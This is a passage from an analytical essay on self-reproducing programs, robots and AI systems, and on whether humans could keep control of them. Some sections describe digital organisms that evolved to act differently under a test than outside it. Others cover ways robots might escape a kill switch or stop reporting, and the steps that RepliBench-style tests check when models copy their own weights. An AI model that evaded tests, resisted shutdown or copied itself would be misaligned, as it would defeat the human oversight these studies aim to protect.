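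Ray also switched off mutation and let programs of different sizes compete. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted indefinitely. The 79-instruction programs took about 6 million steps to beat a rival of 93 instructions, and less than a million to eliminate one that needed 40 per cent more steps than normal to copy itself. When 20 sizes started together, only the eight smallest were left after 30 million steps. When Ray added a parasite to the same starting mixture, 16 sizes, including the parasite, were still there after 35 million. Competitive exclusion occurred in Tierra, but it required a sizeable difference in efficiency, and adding one species could prevent much of it.

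### Complex abilities in Avida

Much of the evolution in Tierra changed how programs copied themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues examined whether selection could also build complex abilities. They used Avida, which *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* calls the most widely used software for this kind of research.

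Each population had room for 3,600 programs, and each new program replaced an existing one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. At first, each copy had about 0.225 errors on average. Processor time was also limited, and a program could earn a larger share by performing any of nine logical operations on numbers. The easiest doubled the program's share, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they agree.

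After almost 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues left one or two of the easier operations unrewarded in another 360 populations, and 124 of these evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although these populations produced nearly twice as many different programs. In the population they examined most closely, EQU depended on 35 instructions and failed if any one of them was disabled. The step just before EQU appeared had cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half, but EQU would not have worked without it.

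Random errors and selection can therefore produce an ability that looks designed, if simpler abilities bring an advantage along the way. In Avida, the researchers did not choose individual programs, but they decided which abilities to reward, so they did not leave selection entirely to the surroundings. Selection pressure can also come from other evolving programs, as in the later Avida study *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*.

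### Programs that stopped copying when tested

Charles Ofria, a co-author of the 2003 study, once tried to prevent Avida programs from evolving to reproduce faster, because he wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction in isolation and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test always supplied the same input numbers, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they appeared sterile in the test but multiplied quickly outside it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman and colleagues, describes this and similar cases.

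Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Reproduction rates still rose, because some programs now only sometimes performed the operations that earned extra processor time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

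The first two attempts support the claim of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that incomplete control selects for evasion, while the third shows that a better control can work. Besides making errors, the early tests examined each mutant only once and never examined its exact copies. If such a test catches 90 per cent of faster mutants, and fifty of them arise, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.5 per cent. Its exact copies then multiply untested, and any new mutant among its descendants passes if it is no faster than its already fast parent. A control that examines every copy in every generation is much harder to escape, because a variant has to evade it each time.

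Selection produced the deception without any intent, as it did the moth's false markings. Ofria's system deleted the fast programs that showed their speed and kept those that happened not to.

### Self-copying programs from random code

The first self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida were written by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether such programs could arise from random code. The researchers filled a memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters and treated each string as a program in a language with only ten instructions. In every round, the system joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran the result and cut it in two again. It offered no rewards and had no copying routine, but some instructions could copy characters from one place to another. A string could therefore reproduce by writing itself over its partner,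 and the copy inherited its characters. Space was scarce because the number of strings never changed.

Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Few of these programs can have been present at the start, since only three of 1,000 shorter runs of 128 rounds each ended in a takeover. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

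Members of the same Google team qualified this in July 2026. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used a test that recognises a self-copying program directly, without waiting for it to take over. When strings interacted, the first self-copying program appeared after an average of about 5 million tested programs over 100 runs. Drawing strings at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when the researchers adjusted the draw so that half the characters were instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, although random search beat it only after people had chosen a favourable mixture of characters. A takeover still requires interaction, because strings that never meet cannot overwrite each other.

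The choice of language mattered more. In one version of the language Forth, self-copying programs took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no takeover occurred even after billions of executions, though self-copying programs spread readily when the researchers planted them. The shortest one they wrote was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes have to be right, only about one random 25-byte string in 10^60 will work. Self-copying can thus arise by accident when it takes only a few characters. An intelligent robot's software would be vastly longer, so its ability to copy itself would have to come from a designer, the robot's own programming or existing file-copying tools.

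### Copying and problem-solving together

In another Google study from July 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) combined random starting programs with rewards. They began with 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, written in the instructions of a real processor, the Z80. They divided the programs among 32 areas and gave each area its own polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. As in the earlier work, programs met in pairs and could overwrite each other, and offspring inherited the bytes. Space and opportunities to interact were both scarce. A program that gave the right answers for three test numbers could interact almost every time it was selected, and any other program only 30 per cent of the time. The system itself never copied a program. Most experiments had 100 runs of a million rounds each.

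The first self-copying programs to spread needed all 32 of their bytes for copying. As they multiplied, the number of solved problems fell, because they overwrote programs that could calculate but not reproduce. They were later replaced by programs that needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems then grew. The compact copying method also took over when there were no problems to solve, partly because it survives mutations better, but it took longer. When the researchers disabled the instructions it used, another compact method evolved in its place.

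The researchers also made programs less likely to interact if they took many steps to calculate their answer. Programs then evolved to stop as soon as they had it. In a minority of runs, they stopped during the test but not when they met a partner. These programs halted only if one of the processor's registers, which hold numbers, did not contain zero. That register contained zero in every meeting but usually another number in the test. Stopping saved time and did not help the programs pass, so it was less troublesome than what happened to Ofria. But in both cases, a regular difference between the test and normal operation was enough for selection to produce different behaviour in the two situations.

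As in Avida, difficult abilities depended on easier ones. When each area was completely isolated, programs solved only the simplest type of polynomial. When 5 per cent of pairings could draw a partner from anywhere, solutions to easy problems spread and became starting points for harder ones. Concentrating the whole population on a single problem didn't help, even though 32 times as many programs were then working on it. Populations solved more of the hard problems when the researchers supplied perfect copying than when copying had to evolve.

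### Reproduction without adaptation

A population can reproduce and vary for a long time without becoming better at anything. In October 2026, Jain, Reimers and Nichele reported an example in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*. Each square of a grid had its own tiny neural network, defined by 44 numbers, which determined the square's next state from the states around it. A square could inherit a randomly altered copy of a living neighbour's network, and it died if its network's output fell below a threshold. Living space was limited.

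The researchers tried 1,680 settings on small grids and 24 on larger ones, with five random starts for each. With 20 of the 24 settings on larger grids, the population lasted all 1,000 generations. In the other four, the lifespan was only four generations and networks were replaced so often that few working ones survived long enough to spread. Selection only removed networks that failed to keep their square alive, so Jain and colleagues describe the lineages as drifting apart rather than adapting.

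The networks did not copy themselves, because the rules of the simulation did the copying. A varied population of self-reproducing robots could last for centuries without evolving to take more resources, if robots that took more left no more copies than the others.

### Why novelty runs out

Life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Researchers call this open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity, and reports that researchers have not fully agreed on a definition.

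Computer experiments have mostly failed to produce evolution that keeps generating new adaptations. According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau of complexity. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) says that populations usually adapt in a burst and then stagnate once they have settled on a solution that small changes cannot improve.

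Ray's longest runs of Tierra look more like a plateau, although he considered the system open-ended. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them, and Ray saw no lasting shift to another size range after that. Two communities died out soon after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. The rate of copying errors had stayed the same, so copies of that length contained an average of 0.3 to 1.4 errors. Ray suspected that the programs had become too long to copy accurately, as the error threshold would predict.

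The size of the world also limits what programs can evolve to do. Cicala and colleagues attribute the limit on what their programs could solve partly to the programs' fixed length of 32 bytes and partly to their having no way to cooperate on a problem. Random mutation may be another limit. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) instead uses language models to evolve programs that fight each other in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Machines that design their successors might likewise keep improving where evolution through random errors would stall.

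These plateaus count against the idea that competition among self-copying programs must lead to ever more capable ones. They do little to rule out harm from a single mutation, since Tierra's first parasites appeared long before any plateau.

### Closed worlds with free materials

In all these worlds the experimenters fixed the supply of memory and processor time, so no program could enlarge the memory it ran in, however well it competed. Ray could reverse the direction of evolution by changing how he divided processor time among the programs. When every program got a turn of the same length, short programs did best because they finished copying themselves sooner. When longer programs got disproportionately long turns, size became an advantage, and in one such run programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

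Ray deliberately confined Tierra's programs to a simulated machine because he feared that evolving programs written for real computers could become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. To the real computer, his programs were data, as harmless as a text file. He also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, since almost any random change breaks it, whereas he had designed Tierra's language to tolerate errors. Later experiments with Z80 instructions suggest that the fragility of machine code offers less protection than he thought, although those programs were tiny and also ran in a simulation.

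Programs in these worlds also need few resources to reproduce. Ray's laptop ran about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, enough for almost 15,000 copies of the ancestor. The copies required no material, because the memory already existed and deleting one program made room for another. NASA's lunar factory, if it had complete closure, would have had to process thousands of tons of soil for each copy. Programs inside a simulated computer do not need closure, because people supply the hardware and electricity.

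Copying a program takes little computation, so generations are also short. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU first appeared after more than 4,000 generations, again counted at the ancestor's copying speed. If robots took a year to build one another, the same number of generations would take more than 4,000 years.

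## Physical robots that evolve or reproduce

Copying a robot, unlike copying a program, takes plastic, metal, motors and chips, which someone or something has to assemble. Assumption 2 is that machines could do all of this without people. Since 2000, several laboratories have built machines that do part of it, including robots whose designs evolve but which cannot build anything, and machines that assemble copies of themselves but pass on no inherited changes.

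### Evolved in a computer, printed in plastic

A few months after Joy's article appeared, *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) described robots that a computer had designed and a 3D printer had built. Each design was a list of bars, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons that control the motors. The program started with 200 empty designs and altered them at random, for instance by adding a bar or connecting a neuron to one. It simulated every design, measured how far each travelled, and favoured those that travelled farthest as parents of new designs. For the first several tens of generations, usually none of the designs moved. A typical run lasted 300 to 600 generations and tested about 100,000 designs.

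A commercial printer then made three of the winners, taking between 12 and 22 hours for each. It printed the ball joints already inside their sockets, so the bodies needed no assembly, but people had to snap in the motors. A small computer chip ran the evolved network. The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones. One crawled 35 centimetres, equivalent to 38.4 at full scale, which almost exactly matched the simulation. The other two covered the equivalent of 22.5 and 23.4 centimetres, compared with 59.6 and 85.1 in the simulation, because their limbs slipped on the floor.

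Lipson and Pollack called the whole system "a primitive replicating robot", which overstated what it did. The robots had no sensors and could only crawl. All the generations ran inside the computer, and the system did not make another computer or printer. According to a later review, *Toward Growing Robots*, human help was essential to the result. Joy was still alarmed. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, reported him as saying that there are things people can probably do but shouldn't. Lipson and Pollack thought their work was still a great many steps from anything dangerous, though they hoped that better printers and simulators might lead to what Moravec had called "escape velocity", progress that sustains itself.

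### Cubes that stack up copies

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), from Lipson's next laboratory, at Cornell University, reported robots that physically copied themselves. Each robot was a stack of four cubes, each about 10 centimetres wide. Every cube contained a motor, electromagnets for gripping its neighbours, and the complete program for copying. Each cube could swivel around its long diagonal, which let the stack bend.

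*Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), Cornell's own account, describes how a stack of cubes builds a copy of itself. The stack bends over and puts its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes take new ones from "feeding stations" and add them to the new stack. One robot cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy helps by standing itself up. The process takes about two and a half minutes. People restock the feeding stations, and the table supplies electricity through contacts on its surface.

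Earlier self-copying devices were even more limited. One assembled Lego parts while running along tracks, and another consisted of wooden tiles that tumbled into a new arrangement when someone pushed them. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* presents the move into three dimensions as the main advance. Engineers at MIT worked on a different weakness, the need for an orderly supply of parts. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes how they studied ways for a machine to copy itself correctly from parts that arrive at random.

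One objection is that the cubes were already robots. The blogger pmokeefe (2005), in *Robotics*, wrote that using such complicated blocks lowers the bar for self-reproduction. Building with them is only a few steps up from the robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into a finished twin. If every stack kept copying itself, ten doublings would take 25 minutes and use 4,092 cubes, none of which the robots could make.

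Lipson answered that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. Rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space. The group proposed a measure that gives a low score to a machine that is very simple, makes imperfect copies or needs a lot of outside help. The measure is a sensible way to compare machines, but the cubes still need finished parts to assemble, which puts them at the easiest level of the milestones in the 1980 NASA study.

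The cubes also made only identical copies of themselves, so there were no differences to pass on. Lipson's group later used a program that simulated evolution to design two-dimensional robots that could copy themselves. As Zykov explained in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), the program first searched for a suitable body shape and then for a sequence of movements that would build it. Three designs made complete replicas. The task was still too difficult for the program in three dimensions, so the researchers worked out the movements by hand.

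### The printer that prints printer parts

The cubes made none of their own parts. RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and others developed at the University of Bath, makes many of its parts but cannot assemble them. Edward Sells's *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* describes how the printer produced a set of its own parts, which people assembled into a working copy. That copy then demonstrated replication as well.

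RepRap reports that the printer can make 70 per cent of itself. People buy the rest, supply the plastic and build the machine. The designers intended this division of labour, in which the printer makes useful goods for its owners and they help it to multiply in return, much as Butler thought people would do for machines in general. The project expected later versions to make their own circuits, though not the chips, and hoped that still later ones would make transistors.

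The number of RepRap printers grew quickly at first, and Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 after two and a half years. But existing printers did not remain the source of new ones for long. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) argued that replication was the project's one mistaken idea. Only a tiny fraction of owners ever printed another printer, and a mass-produced model based on the RepRap design cost much less than a homemade one.

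A machine that can make most of its own parts may still lose to a factory that makes only those parts, because the factory is faster and cheaper. Competition could therefore favour robots that leave reproduction to specialised plants, and whoever runs the plants would then decide which robots multiply. Such robots fit poorly with the idea of a robot species. Moravec's argument about prices would still hold, since it concerns robot industries rather than individual robots.

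The printer's design changed over the years as users improved parts and shared their files. This was ordinary breeder selection, since people printed the versions they liked.

### A robot arm that builds and tests generations

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) evolved physical robots instead of simulated ones. They used an industrial robot arm, which they called the "mother robot", to build small crawling robots out of cubes. Some cubes were plain wood, and others contained a motor, a battery and electronics. Each design had between one and five "genes", and each gene specified which cube the arm should pick up, how to turn it and where to glue it.

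The arm carried every finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds. A program kept the fastest designs and produced the rest of the next generation by mutating or combining them. People then took the robots apart and scraped off the glue so that the arm could reuse the cubes. In five runs of ten generations, with ten robots in each generation, the arm built and tested 500 designs. About 96 per cent of construction attempts succeeded. A design that failed got a score of zero and left no descendants.

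The robots became faster in every run. On soft foam, for example, the average speed of the best three rose from 2.8 centimetres a second in the first generation to 6.7 in the last. All three of Lewontin's conditions held, and this time selection acted on real machines, so the results did not depend on how accurately a simulation modelled the floor's friction.

But the arm allowed only a narrow range of robots to evolve. It could not lift more than 550 grams, which ruled out any robot with more than three motors. Every half-built robot also had to stay upright on its own. In the four runs with that restriction, a single body type took over the population. In the fifth run, people held unstable robots upright during construction, and new successful shapes were still appearing in the last generation. That run also began with proven designs from the earlier runs, so the extra freedom was not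 the only difference.

None of the 500 robots could build anything. In von Neumann's terms, the arm and the desktop computer were the constructor, the copier and the controller, and the crawling robots were only D, the extra device. A mutation could lengthen a crawler's stride but could not improve the arm. The population could not have continued if the arm had broken down.

### Robot offspring

The computer scientist Ágoston Eiben and his colleagues have tried for over a decade to evolve robots in the real world. Their scheme, the "Triangle of Life", has three stages. A computer mixes or mutates the specifications of parent robots, a production facility builds the offspring, and each new robot learns to use its body before it can become a parent. *Machine Zygote* (2026) cites this scheme and describes research of this kind as a mature field.

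The physical results are still modest. In 2016, the group's Robot Baby Project demonstrated offspring that shared an arena with their parents. Tomczak and Eiben (2020), in *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, tested a "spider", a "gecko" and their offspring in three real-world settings. This is sexual reproduction in the sense that the offspring's specification came from two parents, but it covers a single generation, and the parents did not help build the offspring.

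The Autonomous Robot Evolution project went much further in automating construction. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) explains how the system turns a design evolved in simulation into a working machine. A printer makes a plastic skeleton. A robot arm inserts a "head" with a processor and battery, then uses it as a handle to pull the skeleton off the printer. The arm clips on wheels, sensors or leg joints, which the group calls organs, and plugs their cables into the head. The robot receives its control program by radio, and nobody has to touch it.

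Angus and colleagues present the system as a source of lessons rather than a success to imitate. Printing from a flat plate gave each robot a flat underside, where feet, ridges or better clearance would have been useful for a ground robot. The arm needed open space above every part it attached. With the original power circuit, the battery could run only two leg joints at full strength. Many of the evolved robots were flat rings with a few wheels and sensors around the edge, though one had a plastic wedge that helped it slide around obstacles.

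The group tried two ways to deal with designs that the machinery could not build. Discarding them ended many lines of descent and made the population less varied. Repairing them automatically kept more lines going, but a small change to the specification could then alter the robot drastically or not at all. Both outcomes hinder selection, which works best when offspring differ slightly from their parents. Avida needed neither method, because any string of instructions could at least run. Physical evolution is therefore likely to be slower than computer experiments suggest, even without counting the time needed to build each generation.

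### Frog cells that gather more frog cells

Living cells avoid some of these difficulties because they carry their own energy and machinery. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took stem cells from frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells. Within days the balls grew tiny moving hairs and began to swim. The researchers put twelve of these "xenobots" into a dish with some 60,000 loose cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed cells into piles, and over five days the larger piles grew into new swimming balls, which did not form when the parents were absent.

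People then had to move the offspring to a dish with fresh cells. In four of five trials the process stopped after one generation, and in the fifth after two. The offspring were fewer and smaller in each generation, until they were too small to swim.

To prolong replication, the team simulated many body shapes and selected those that achieved the most generations. The best shape they could make was a C, like Pac-Man. Xenobots sculpted into this shape produced larger offspring and continued for up to four generations. However, the offspring were plain balls. Because they did not inherit the C shape, natural selection could not have preserved it.

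"It's very hard, actually, to get the system to keep reproducing," Kriegman said in Brown (2021), *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, a University of Vermont article. His colleague Joshua Bongard described the xenobots as easy to extinguish and said that pandemics and climate change worried him more. His assessment seems right, since the xenobots produced very few copies and needed a laboratory to survive for a month.

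### Robots that absorb parts of other robots

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) is about growth and repair in robots. The team built motorised bars with magnets at both ends. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, stretches to 43, and can crawl slowly on its own. The bars join to form larger robots, which can take in loose bars or parts of other robots. The team calls this metabolism, provided the robots receive only energy and more parts of the same type, with no help from other machinery.

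In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. It then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope. In another test, a robot dropped a bar with a flat battery and replaced it with a fresh one. A finished tetrahedron could reach through a slot and lift other bars into position to form a second one. Once the researchers had settled on a set-up, this succeeded in three of ten attempts.

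The bars moved under their own power, but an operator at a keyboard controlled them in every physical experiment. The operator needed dozens of attempts to fold them into a tetrahedron, while the team adjusted the obstacle and the carpet. Wyder and colleagues argue that bars moving at random would eventually form one too, but their simulations give little support to this. Random movement never produced a tetrahedron in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, which puts the chance per run below about one in 670 with 95 per cent confidence.

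The bars cost more than $200 each in materials, and the robots cannot make them. The experiment is still relevant to the scenario in a way the cubes are not, because if robots can use parts from other robots, they become resources for each other, as in Moravec's space wilderness. Some competition among machines would then be for each other's bodies rather than for anything people need. In Columbia Engineering's account of the work, Wyder says that truly autonomous robots must be able to sustain themselves physically as well as think for themselves.

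### Robots that build robots in industry

Factories are much closer to large-scale robot production than any of these laboratories. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer of industrial robots, has for decades used its own robots to help make new ones, and robots do a large part of the work on its production lines. In early 2025, two American makers of humanoid robots, Apptronik and Figure, announced plans for humanoids to help assemble more humanoids. Those plans would be fulfilled even if the humanoids only carried boxes or tightened a few screws.

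Assumption 2 depends on how much of the remaining human work robots can take over. Conventional industrial robots repeat fixed movements, and people handle the tasks that vary. Newer robots run on AI models that interpret camera images and instructions, so they can deal with more variation.

Even so, small failure rates add up when a job has many steps. If building a robot took 100 steps and each succeeded 96 per cent of the time, only 1.7 per cent of robots would be built correctly at the first attempt. If the robot doing the building caught nine failures in ten and corrected them by trying again, each step would succeed 99.6 per cent of the time, and about two-thirds of robots would be built correctly.

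An AI model that could both write programs and operate a body would have two of the abilities the scenario requires. It would have to be shown to work on real machines, because success in a simulator does not always carry over to them, as Lipson and Pollack found when their robots slipped on a real floor.

Progress of this kind would gradually remove people from the mines, plants and warehouses that together already make robots. Closure would rise for industry as a whole, but individual robots would still be unable to copy themselves.

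### The parts that still come from people

The parts that researchers bought for these experiments are a good guide to what robots cannot yet make for themselves. Brodbeck and colleagues printed plastic cases for their active cubes but bought nearly everything inside: a hobby servo motor, a small controller board, a Bluetooth radio and a lithium battery. They also bought the arm and the machine that melted the glue. Angus and colleagues used ready-made printers, motors, batteries and chips. Wyder and colleagues designed their bars around standard components so that others could build them. RepRap's plans did not include making chips.

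Bearings seldom appear on such lists because they come inside the motors and arm joints, which the robots could not make either. According to *Robot Evolution*, no 3D printer could produce a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors as of 2021, though Eiben and his co-authors expected this to be temporary. The missing items are much the same as the "vitamin parts" of NASA's lunar factory.

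People run the plants that make these parts. Some plants, especially chip factories, are highly automated, but engineers still design the processes, repair the equipment and obtain the materials. The machines that make chips come from other specialised plants, which have their own suppliers. To do without people, a robot population would need to take over this entire network or find a simpler way to make its parts.

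People could therefore stop any existing robot line by withholding parts, but only in principle, because nobody controls the supply. Anyone can order a servo motor or a controller board, and the seller doesn't know whether it will go into a toy or into a machine that builds machines. A restriction would have to apply further up the supply chain, where there are few producers, and it would also affect the makers of ordinary appliances, who depend on the same chips.

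### Proposals to keep reproduction stoppable

Researchers considered how to control evolving robots well before the robots could do any harm. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk argued in *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012) that experiments with evolving physical systems might need isolation like that used for dangerous microbes. Because isolation would defeat the purpose of some applications, such as waste-eating organisms or tiny robots in the human body, they wanted those to have a "kill switch" that supervisors could use at any time.

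In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben and three co-authors expected that robots able to reproduce and evolve more or less by themselves would exist within a decade. They distinguished three dangers. The robots might multiply until they exhausted local supplies of space, energy or materials. Selection for a task might reward harmful shortcuts, such as demolishing houses to get building stone. The robots might also become so much more capable than people that they ended up arranging human lives, as parents do for children, without injuring anyone.

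Eiben and his co-authors mainly proposed allowing reproduction only in a central facility. Robots could work anywhere, but only the centre would have the printers and assembly arms to make more. Its staff could limit the number of new robots per day, examine each specification before building it, test the new robots, and shut down the process if necessary. The co-authors also suggested simulating where evolution might lead, and giving robots values that make them unwilling to reproduce outside the centre. These values could change as the population evolved, so the staff would have to check that each new robot still had them.

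The systems in Cambridge and Bristol already work this way because crawling robots cannot build anything, so adopting the proposal now would require little change. It would have to become a deliberate rule once robots could operate a printer and an assembly arm themselves.

Eiben and his co-authors also considered how robots might escape. They thought it conceivable but very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre, and suggested making each robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. They thought it more realistic that robots might stop reporting what they do, and suggested that each carry a recorder like an aircraft's. Robots might also evolve big eyes or appealing sounds, and people who had grown fond of them might give them extra energy, let them reproduce or hesitate to use the kill switch. Some people might object to the switch on principle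 if they came to regard the robots as a form of life.

The central facility is a strong safeguard against robots of animal intelligence, the kind Eiben and his co-authors mainly had in mind. It is weaker against Moravec's robots, which could design a second facility and order the equipment for it. A rule for one facility also doesn't bind a company or government that builds its own and sets no limit.

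Evolving robots would also be harder to control in the places where they would be most useful. Eiben and his co-authors mention the seafloor, very deep mines and other planets, where robots would have to adapt without direct human oversight. On Mars, the facility would have to run without staff, and a radio command to shut it down would take at least several minutes to arrive. The inspections and daily limits would depend on software, and the robots most useful to send would be those best able to repair or rebuild the equipment that enforced these safeguards.

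## Tests of AI systems that copy or reprogram themselves

The NASA team of 1980 doubted that any built-in rule would restrain a machine that could reprogram itself. There are now programs that rewrite their own code and programs that can install copies of themselves on other computers. Researchers can test such software without building a mine or a chip factory, so there is more direct evidence about whether machines can design and program their successors (assumption 1) than about robots that reproduce.

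### A program that rewrites itself

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which would change its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test.

Their system breeds coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model its instructions and tools. Agents can rewrite the surrounding program but not the language model, which stays the same throughout. Each round has four steps:

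1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. A high test score improves an agent's chances and having many offspring reduces them, but they never fall to zero.
2. The parent examines the records of its own tests, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, ten at first and more if it does well.
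4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had begun to attempt a task several times and pick the best solution. These changes also helped when the researchers ran the finished agent with a different language model.

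In one comparison, the original agent did all the rewriting, and progress soon tapered off. In another, the system kept only the latest working version, so one bad change held back every later version. Some ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents. Similarly, in Avida, the step before EQU had cut a program's rate of reproduction.

Lewontin's three conditions hold here, since the agents differ, their offspring inherit the altered code, and high scorers leave more offspring. But people chose the benchmarks and wrote the rule for picking parents, and the agents could change neither, so this is breeder selection. Selection also supplied little of the information in the new code. There were never more than 80 agents to choose from, so all 80 choices of parent amount to at most about 395 bits, or roughly fifty characters of text. The language model, guided by the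 test records, supplied nearly everything else.

The choice of benchmark affects which agents this process produces. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used during the run, the best agent scored 38 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Picking the top scorer on a small set of tasks favours agents that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark does not measure safety, repeated rewriting could make unsafe behaviour worse over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which they monitored and kept in an isolated environment.

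Later systems have changed how agents are selected and modified. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent together with all its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The ability to edit this procedure does not by itself allow a system to set its own criteria for success.

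### Inventing better AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its most important component, the language model. To improve that model, an AI system would have to do the work of AI researchers, and AI systems can already do parts of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. The success rate was about 20 per cent in 2024, and fifteen months later AI systems had essentially solved the benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from rather vague instructions.

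Reproducing a result or running a known type of training is easier than inventing a better method. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, but that no AI system could yet design its successor without human help, which The Decoder calls full recursive self-improvement.

In an interview published in late November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links self-improvement to a faster release schedule. It uses the term loosely, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI can be a major factor in this sense while people still direct most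 of the work.

How much time AI saves depends heavily on the human work that remains. If people still have to steer nine code changes in ten and spend no time on the tenth, programming goes only about 1.1 times as fast when steering a change takes as long as writing it, and about 4.4 times as fast when steering takes a quarter as long. Research as a whole might still speed up much less, because experiments also have to wait for computers.

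In June 2026, people at Anthropic still chose the research goals, judged the results and decided which systems went forward, according to Jungco's *Anthropic Warning*. The Decoder adds that, by Anthropic's account, people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. People can still have control while making few of the decisions, like a dog breeder who leaves the feeding and training to others but decides which dogs have puppies.

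For software, assumption 1 is already partly true. AI systems do a growing share of the work on their successors, including some of the training, but people still set the goals and decide which systems go forward. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale, proposed by scientists in China, in which people largely lead development at the lower levels and AI systems take over more of it at the higher ones. A scale like this fits the evidence better than a single "small step".

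### Tests of copying

To copy itself, an AI system must transfer its weights, the software that runs them and its instructions to another computer, and then start the copy. A model that a company runs only on its own servers normally cannot access its own weights, so these tests mostly use models that anyone can download.

RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on a computer and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. RepliBench did not test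 the steps in sequence. If copying required four steps in a row, each with a 7 per cent chance of success and only one attempt allowed, the model would succeed about once in 42,000 tries.

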